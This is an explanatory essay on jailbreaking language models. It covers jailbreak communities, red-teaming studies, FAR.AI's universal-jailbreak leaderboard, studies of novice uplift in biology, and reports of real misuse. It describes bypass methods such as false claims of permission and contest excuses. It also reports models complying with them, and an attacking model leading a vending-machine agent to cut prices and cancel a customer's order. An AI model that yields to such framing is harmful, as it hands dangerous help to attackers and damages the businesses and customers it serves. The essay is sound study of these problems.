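### Why the ideas outlast the prompts

In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of the large families of jailbreak prompts fell from 67.1% to 10.3%. The model answered plain questions about as often as before, so the change seems to have targeted the jailbreak prompts. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside a known jailbreak. Lightly rewording the prompts restored much of their effect.

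Once a prompt is public, the developer can read it and easily block that exact wording. The idea behind it is harder to block when honest users depend on it too. For example, a bookshop that runs a chat model can block a particular false claim to be a novel's editor on the day it appears on a forum, but it can't block every such claim without turning away the real editor.

The interviewees had already noticed that specific techniques went out of date sooner than general strategies. After seeing the classic form of prompt injection fail against an Anthropic model, one of them wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022. That was too optimistic about prompt injection in general, which researchers were still studying in 2026. The same interviewee expected attacks that exploit "inherent ambiguities" about what is appropriate to outlive those that tell a model to ignore its rules.

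Later evidence supports the second guess. False claims of permission still worked in the 2026 Talos logs, and attacks that reframed the request did far better than fixed disguises in Franco's HackAgent tests.

### How the communities have changed

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a thread there in which one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, and another user supplied a deepfake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED asked about them, but the reason it gave for banning the forum was its rule against breaking the site.

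Some of the users moved to Discord, and others moved their prompts to decentralised platforms. The social network X also changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb suggests that the big platforms acted together, but offers little evidence beyond the timing. These bans may make jailbreaks harder for casual users to find but also make them last longer, because more of the sharing happens in private.

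Prompts may also have become less portable between models. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 weaknesses from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological approaches did much better than technical ones, and success on one model did not reliably predict success on another. In 2023, by contrast, the best prompts written for ChatGPT also worked over 90% of the time on four other models. If this change is real, experience with a particular model is more useful than it was. But the two studies chose and scored their prompts differently, so the comparison is rough.

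People now also sell jailbreaks. By late 2023, Shen and colleagues had seen users package jailbreaks with models and offer them as a service on websites. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that, according to security researchers, resold jailbroken access to Grok. Customers of such services pay for someone else's experience, so they don't need to know how to jailbreak a model themselves.

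### From hobby to recruitment

Companies learned from hobbyists early on. One professional told Inie and colleagues that a corporate team had first used methods from academic research. When the team moved on to language models, it started over and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. The attackers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some received a fixed payment, some competed for prizes, and others responded to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

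Public competitions attract people a company might never think to hire. The hacking conference DEF CON hosted large red-teaming events in 2023 and 2024. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from these events and from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. A minority were attacks. In the rest, people asked general knowledge questions or tested what the model could do, probably in preparation for an attack.

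AI developers have also adopted the bug bounty from the security industry. Anthropic set up a programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Governments also employ skilled attackers, including at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. These partners will also get access to the safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them during testing.

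*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) provided some early evidence that human attackers were worth recruiting. Human red-teamers who could talk to a model over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. But the automated attacks had only one turn, so the study couldn't separate the effect of using a human from the effect of a longer conversation. The study is also old, and automated attackers such as HackAgent have since become better at adapting to refusals.

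### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Even experienced attackers look mostly for what a contest's organiser asks them to find. In HackAPrompt, an early public contest, participants nearly always had to make a model print one fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues suspected this goal might have influenced participants' strategies.

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly, using AI models as the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers and had a model rewrite them to target three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. This gave

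5 originals × 3 harms × 3 levels = 45 sets of instructions.

For each set, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. About 20,800 produced usable results:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named very specifically | 17.3% |
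| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |

Feffer and colleagues think that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may prompt a refusal. That is plausible, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, of which there were only five, so something else about those originals could explain the difference. The results for level of detail are firmer because the researchers varied it themselves, though the best level depended on the harm. Attacks aimed at psychological harm worked best with very specific instructions, and attacks aimed at physical harm worked best with broad ones.

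These effects are fairly small. The four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in the statistical model. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. That conclusion probably wouldn't hold for a wider range of models, since the closed models in Cisco's tests differed far more than these did.

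Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The number of problems an exercise finds depends on its instructions as well as on the model, so organisers should publish the instructions or at least describe them. If the bookshop tells its testers to look for leaked endings, a clean report doesn't show whether the chatbot would reveal another customer's address.

Human red-teamers might be less sensitive to the wording of instructions than an AI attacker, because they get bored, notice odd things and wander off the task. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for a study with people.

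### What researchers disclose

Researchers who find a jailbreak often tell the developer first and then decide how much to publish. Shen and colleagues reported their results to five organisations, including OpenAI, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. They released their collection of prompts anyway, so that developers and other researchers could study it. Feffer and colleagues planned to notify the developers of the five open-weight models before any release, and to share the attacks only on request, with researchers and the developers' safety teams.

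Creo and colleagues worry that academics who publish sophisticated methods could give ordinary users attacks they would never have invented. The interviewees mostly took the opposite view. Some wanted the public and software companies to know how easily the models broke, and one argued that nobody should build certain applications until prompt injection was fixed.

The case for publishing everything was stronger in 2023, when the models could do less damage and developers were slower to respond. Today a private report is usually enough to get a closed model fixed, provided the developer responds to it, and outsiders can learn how serious the problem was from a general description and a success rate.

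Publication can also make a jailbreak more serious. In the severity framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, two of the four scores concern how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem. One is ease of weaponisation, which is low if the method takes skilled prompting and many retries. The other is discoverability, which is low if finding the method takes specialist knowledge and high if it is already widely available online. A researcher who posts a working prompt could therefore raise both scores.

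### The law and permission

Jailbreaking a model in good faith is a legal grey area, according to PiunikaWeb. In 2022 the US Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. It was also written with conventional software flaws in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules.

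Researchers depend heavily on the developer's permission. The HackerOne programme invites people to attack Fable 5, but only to look for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out of their study. Malicious users don't wait for permission, so a company that ignores such requests mostly keeps out people who would have reported what they found.

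## How much familiarity matters

A person who is good at jailbreaking may have any of three kinds of knowledge. The first, jailbreak familiarity, is experience with how models refuse and which methods have worked before. The second is knowledge of one model's habits, such as which excuses tend to work on it. This may be no use against another model or even the next version of the same one. The third is knowledge of the subject being asked about, which helps the person ask the right question and notice a wrong answer.

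Customers trying to get a bookshop's chatbot to reveal endings can have different kinds of knowledge. Someone familiar with jailbreaks has already gotten other shops' chatbots to reveal endings. A regular has learned that this chatbot reveals the endings of short stories more readily. A keen mystery reader can tell that the chatbot must be wrong when it names a character who died in chapter two as the culprit. Experiments usually vary only one kind of knowledge, so a study that seems to measure jailbreaking skill may be measuring something else.

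### Novices and experts in 2024

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or lower counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which gave four groups of 23.

The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

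Human annotators scored the replies, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more detail. The experts got detailed answers more often and had higher total scores, while some novices got only refusals.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. This never worked, and neither did the small changes that 21 of the novices tried next. Forty-one of the experts imitated known jailbreaks, often including their keywords. Novices reinvented some of the same methods, but their versions were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. They also invented a kind of excuse that the researchers hadn't seen before, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

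Experience seems to have helped people avoid dead ends without being essential. It is harder to say how large the advantage was. The total scores added up every success, so they reflected persistence as well as skill, and enthusiasts may have kept going longer. People rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or higher. GPT-3.5 was also easy to jailbreak by today's standards, and when many methods work, a beginner has a good chance of finding one.

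Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.12), but with 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nine of the 46 people who had help also used it badly, asking ChatGPT outright to design a prompt for fake news, which it refused to do.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues made a much larger comparison for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, using four companies' flagship models at the time. They started from FAR.AI's catalogue of 67 jailbreak building blocks. Twenty-three are core strategies that can carry a harmful request, and the other 44 are additions. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

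The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked one experienced red-teamer to choose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the red-teamer's experience affected only the choice of additions.

There were 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Trying everything on every model would have taken

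1,500 combinations × 360 requests × 4 models = 2,160,000 tests,

so the researchers weeded out weak combinations in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24. The survivors faced all 72 requests in that domain. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. It needed to do this in only one of the five domains to count in the totals:

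| Model | Random choice (of 1,000) | Expert choice (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's set was half the size. The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. At these rates, someone choosing at random would need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak of Grok and 56 to find one of Gemini, while someone choosing like the expert would need one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini.

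The expert did no better than chance against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because nothing worked on either model. However, 500 failures in a row don't rule out a low success rate. If a proportion *p* of the expert's kind of choices worked, the probability of that many failures would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.6%, so perhaps one such choice in 170 would succeed. Still, a random combination had a better chance against Grok than an expert's choice had against Fable 5, so in this test the choice of model mattered more than the attacker's knowledge.

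The July figures predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, and a new version can improve in one domain but not in others. For example, the jailbreaks the expert chose included ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 but none of Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

### What the prices mean

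In FAR.AI's best-known figures, random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the amount spent on the model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to be reasonably sure that it works. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of testing candidates one at a time and stopping at the first that proves reliable. Depending on the domain, this was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak of any of the four models. The search had no successes against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could conclude only that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. Different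 assumptions changed the estimates, but the models stayed in the same order.

A jailbreak of Grok that is universal in at least one domain costs $58 on average, and none was universal in biology. But FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, presents $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested".

The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Its makers collected methods from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and adapted them because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. So even the random search relied heavily on other people's familiarity with jailbreaks. The test measures how much one person's judgement adds to that, but a real beginner would start without the toolkit.

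### What the expert added

The red-teamer relied on a few building blocks that raised the success rate and left out many that had no effect or lowered it. The resulting jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains. But the red-teamer did best where random search had already done well. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the red-teamer's success rates and those of random search had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones.

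The test probably couldn't have found anything else, because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks, divide the choices evenly among the core strategies, and pick one set for all the models. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the expert couldn't read a refusal and try something different. The test therefore measured general familiarity with jailbreaks, but not knowledge of a particular model or the ability to invent a method.

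Inventing new attacks seems to matter most against strong defences. The UK AI Security Institute's seven-hour jailbreak, which Davies contrasts with a 10-minute one, required a new attack. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before its launch, while FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known methods on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. These results aren't directly comparable, because the institute had extra access and OpenAI then mitigated the attacks the institute found. But they suggest that a model can withstand many known methods and still be vulnerable to someone who can invent new ones.

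Having only one expert also makes it impossible to separate expertise from that person's taste. Another red-teamer's 500 choices might have done much better or worse.

The automated judge is a further source of error. In a sample that people had labelled by hand, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share everywhere, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would register at about

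0.90 × (1 − 0.236) ≈ 69%,

and so would not count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33%, which would put even a perfect jailbreak below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten combinations did pass in biology against Grok 4.3, but it is safer to read the zeros in biology with some caution. The same error probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. When people checked 200 replies from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no jailbreaks for the judge to miss.

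### Substitutes for experience

A beginner can copy a published jailbreak without understanding it, but lacks a sense of which method suits which model and how to change one that has stopped working. Software can now supply some of that knowledge.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for choosing among 70 known jailbreaks. The method reached average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models. Closed services are harder to attack this way because they can add classifiers and ban accounts that keep trying.

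After their experiment, Yu and colleagues had an AI system revise 766 of the participants' failed prompts, and 729 of the revised versions worked on GPT-3.5. Help from ChatGPT, by contrast, had made no significant difference. The likely reason is that the system could make up to 100 attempts at each prompt, which few people would do.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models, then let each conversation run for ten turns without supervision. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% across 70 harmful requests and conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

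That percentage is easy to misread. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. If every pairing had only a 10% chance on each request, independently of the others, the expected figure would still be

1 − (1 − 0.10)³⁶ ≈ 98%.

With all four attackers counted together, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the maximum harm score on 2.86% of the requests, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 90%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it repeatedly revealed its plan to the target and sometimes confused its own role with the target's.

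The attacking models also relied on human experience. Their instructions described persuasive strategies, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the models mostly stuck to these and showed little creativity of their own. A novice would need to write such instructions or get them from somebody else. The study shows that one person's familiarity with jailbreaks can be very useful to others once it is written down, but someone still needs to have that familiarity.

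OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the public can't use. OpenAI trained it to attack other models while they trained to resist it, so it had to find stronger and more varied attacks as they improved. When tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

These were prompt injections, so the figures don't show how good GPT-Red would be at jailbreaking. But an automated attacker can acquire more than general familiarity. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack. GPT-Red also learned how a single target behaved, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

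Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, far more than a lone beginner could use to make up for a lack of skill. For now, GPT-Red mainly helps defenders. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the Sol version of that model resists all but about one in 2,000 of the direct prompt injections that GPT-Red tries on it.

### Knowing the subject

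An attacker who gets past a refusal still has to use the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, and others could use only the ordinary internet.

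Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues also write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the body of the paper, they write more carefully that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". That description would also fit participants who never mentioned safeguards or whose questions never triggered a refusal. This evidence does not justify their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use.

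Some participants also had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic deployed with its Constitutional Classifiers. The result is still worrying for the other models, because it suggests that people could get a good deal of dual-use help from them without special effort. But we can't infer much from it about how beginners would fare against the best safeguards of late 2026.

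Lack of subject knowledge did hold the participants back. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, and novices with models scored 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some who deferred less were presumably rejecting good answers. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

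Physical work adds another obstacle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on virology work. One group had access to models with their safety classifiers switched off, but only 4 of its 77 members completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people who had the internet alone.

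So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and there were signs of one. The group with models got further through almost every procedure, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only one task had enough successes to check whether previous experience with AI models affected how much the models helped, and there it made no clear difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

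For these people, refusals were not the main barrier, and skill at jailbreaking would not have helped them much. That may be less true today, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025. It is also much less true of cyberattacks, where a model can often carry out the work itself.

### What offenders have needed

Reports of real misuse describe fairly simple excuses. In November 2025, Google said that attackers had posed as students in hacking contests or as security researchers to get help from its Gemini models. The people in Cisco's Talos logs used much the same stories. In one case Google described, Gemini declined to help someone find weaknesses in a system they had broken into, then helped when the person claimed to be in a contest. The attacker kept using the excuse for several weeks.

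That attacker may have started with no jailbreak familiarity. They learned a pattern in the model's behavior from one refusal and one success, and the knowledge stayed useful until somebody noticed. This fits the biology study better than FAR.AI's test, because ordinary dual-use requests often need only a believable reason, while FAR.AI chose requests with little or no legitimate use.

Other cases took more organisation. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Microsoft sued ten members of a group it accused of running a "sophisticated scheme" to get round the protections on its OpenAI service.

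The reports cover hacking skill more than jailbreaking skill. In 2024, OpenAI researchers saw "evolution, not revolution" in covert operations that used the company's tools, as people mostly improved their content and worked more efficiently. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that what separates high-risk from low-risk offenders is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". In other words, how well someone can hack matters less than how well they can direct AI systems through an operation.

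Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits.

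Companies can report only the misuse they catch. People who know jailbreaks well enough to avoid suspicion are less likely to appear in these reports, so the reports probably make offenders look less skilled at jailbreaking than they are. The reports are still good evidence that simple excuses have sometimes been enough, though they can't reliably show how often such excuses fail.

### Scoring the skill a jailbreak takes

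Anthropic's draft severity framework for cyber jailbreaks treats the skill a method requires as part of its danger. It combines scores on four questions:

| Score | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and AI skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack? |
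| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the method? |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The framework treats subject knowledge and jailbreak familiarity separately. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice, and it is lower if the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models an attacker needs to use a jailbreak they already have, so a jailbreak that is very hard to discover can still score high if anyone could use it afterwards.

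A jailbreak with zero capability gain scores CJS-0, however easy it is. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably have scored at or near CJS-0, since Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same things. That result is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the first draft of the scale just after the dispute.

Adding the scores together can understate the risk of a powerful jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find. It loses points for discoverability, but a government's hackers may have the time and expertise to find it. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the risk, but they can't lower it.

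The scores also depend on when somebody assigns them. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score. Its ease of weaponisation can rise too, if someone builds a tool that automates the skilled prompting. A jailbreak that only a few experts could use when Anthropic graded it may therefore need a higher grade later, even if neither the method nor the model has changed.
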